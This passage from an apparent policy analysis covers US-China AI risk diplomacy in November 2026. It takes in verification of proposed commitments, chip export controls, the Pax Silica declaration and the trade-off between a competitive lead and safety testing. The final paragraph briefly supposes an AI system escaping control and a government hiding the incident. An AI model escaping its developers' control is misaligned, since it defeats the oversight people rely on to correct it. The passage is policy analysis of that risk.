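| Report serious incidents | Low, apart from lost secrecy | Only if the incident becomes visible | Both accepted it, without definitions |
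| Keep humans involved in major military actions | Depends on the definition | Hardly | Only the American side has reported it |
| Limit the most capable models | High | Partly, with methods still in development | Neither has proposed it to the other in public |

Both governments made the nuclear promise even though it is almost impossible to verify. Verification matters less when neither side would gain much by cheating. It would matter a great deal for a limit on the most capable models, but the two governments have not got far enough for a proposed limit to fail because they couldn't agree on inspections. Competition is the main obstacle for now, and verification would probably be the next one.

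Brookings recommends that the United States and China begin by sharing methods for dealing with narrow technical risks, and consider red lines or restrictions on release only after they have rebuilt some trust. Tsinghua CISS considers preventing misuse by non-state groups the clearest opportunity for early cooperation. Either government can stop a criminal gang from designing a virus without weakening its position against the other. Safety tests are a little harder to share, because a good test for dangerous biological knowledge may also reveal what the sharing country's own models can do.

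### Chip controls and the fear of accidents

The two governments continued to compete over technology while they prepared to discuss common risks. On 6 November, China expressed "serious concern" about recent American economic restrictions, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026). On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the United States tightened its controls on advanced chips. The new measures also covered overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power.

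Bessent defended the controls as part of American security. He said attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models and the best defence was to keep American laboratories at the frontier. China could still buy Nvidia's H200, a less advanced chip, under licence, but he said it had ordered few because it wanted to develop its own chips. At the UN, China's ambassador had called this kind of policy a quest for hegemony.

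Washington was also organising its partners. On 15 November, the United States and nine other countries signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity at a meeting of Pax Silica, the American initiative on chips and minerals. The other nine were Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Asianet Newsable reports that the signatories promised to protect sensitive technology and important infrastructure and to strengthen trusted supply chains. The coalition's members want secure access to technology and good relations with the country that leads in it. They are not united by a shared moral tradition, since they include liberal democracies, Gulf monarchies and the country with the world's largest Hindu population.

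The effect of the chip controls on safety depends partly on how the United States uses its lead. Suppose American companies are eight months ahead of China's and spend three more months testing a model. They would still be five months ahead. If their lead were only two months, the same tests would put them a month behind. Chip controls could therefore give American companies time to be careful. But a government that values every month of its lead will not want to give up three for tests, and a Chinese company trying to catch up has more reason to skip its own.

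The controls have not yet stopped cooperation on accidents. Trump and Xi met as planned, and Bessent said that keeping humans involved in military operations had "nothing to do with competition". That would be harder to believe in a real emergency, which the channel has not yet had to deal with. To report that an AI system has escaped control, a government may have to reveal what the system can do and how badly its developer guarded it. A government competing for advantage would prefer to hide both from its rival.
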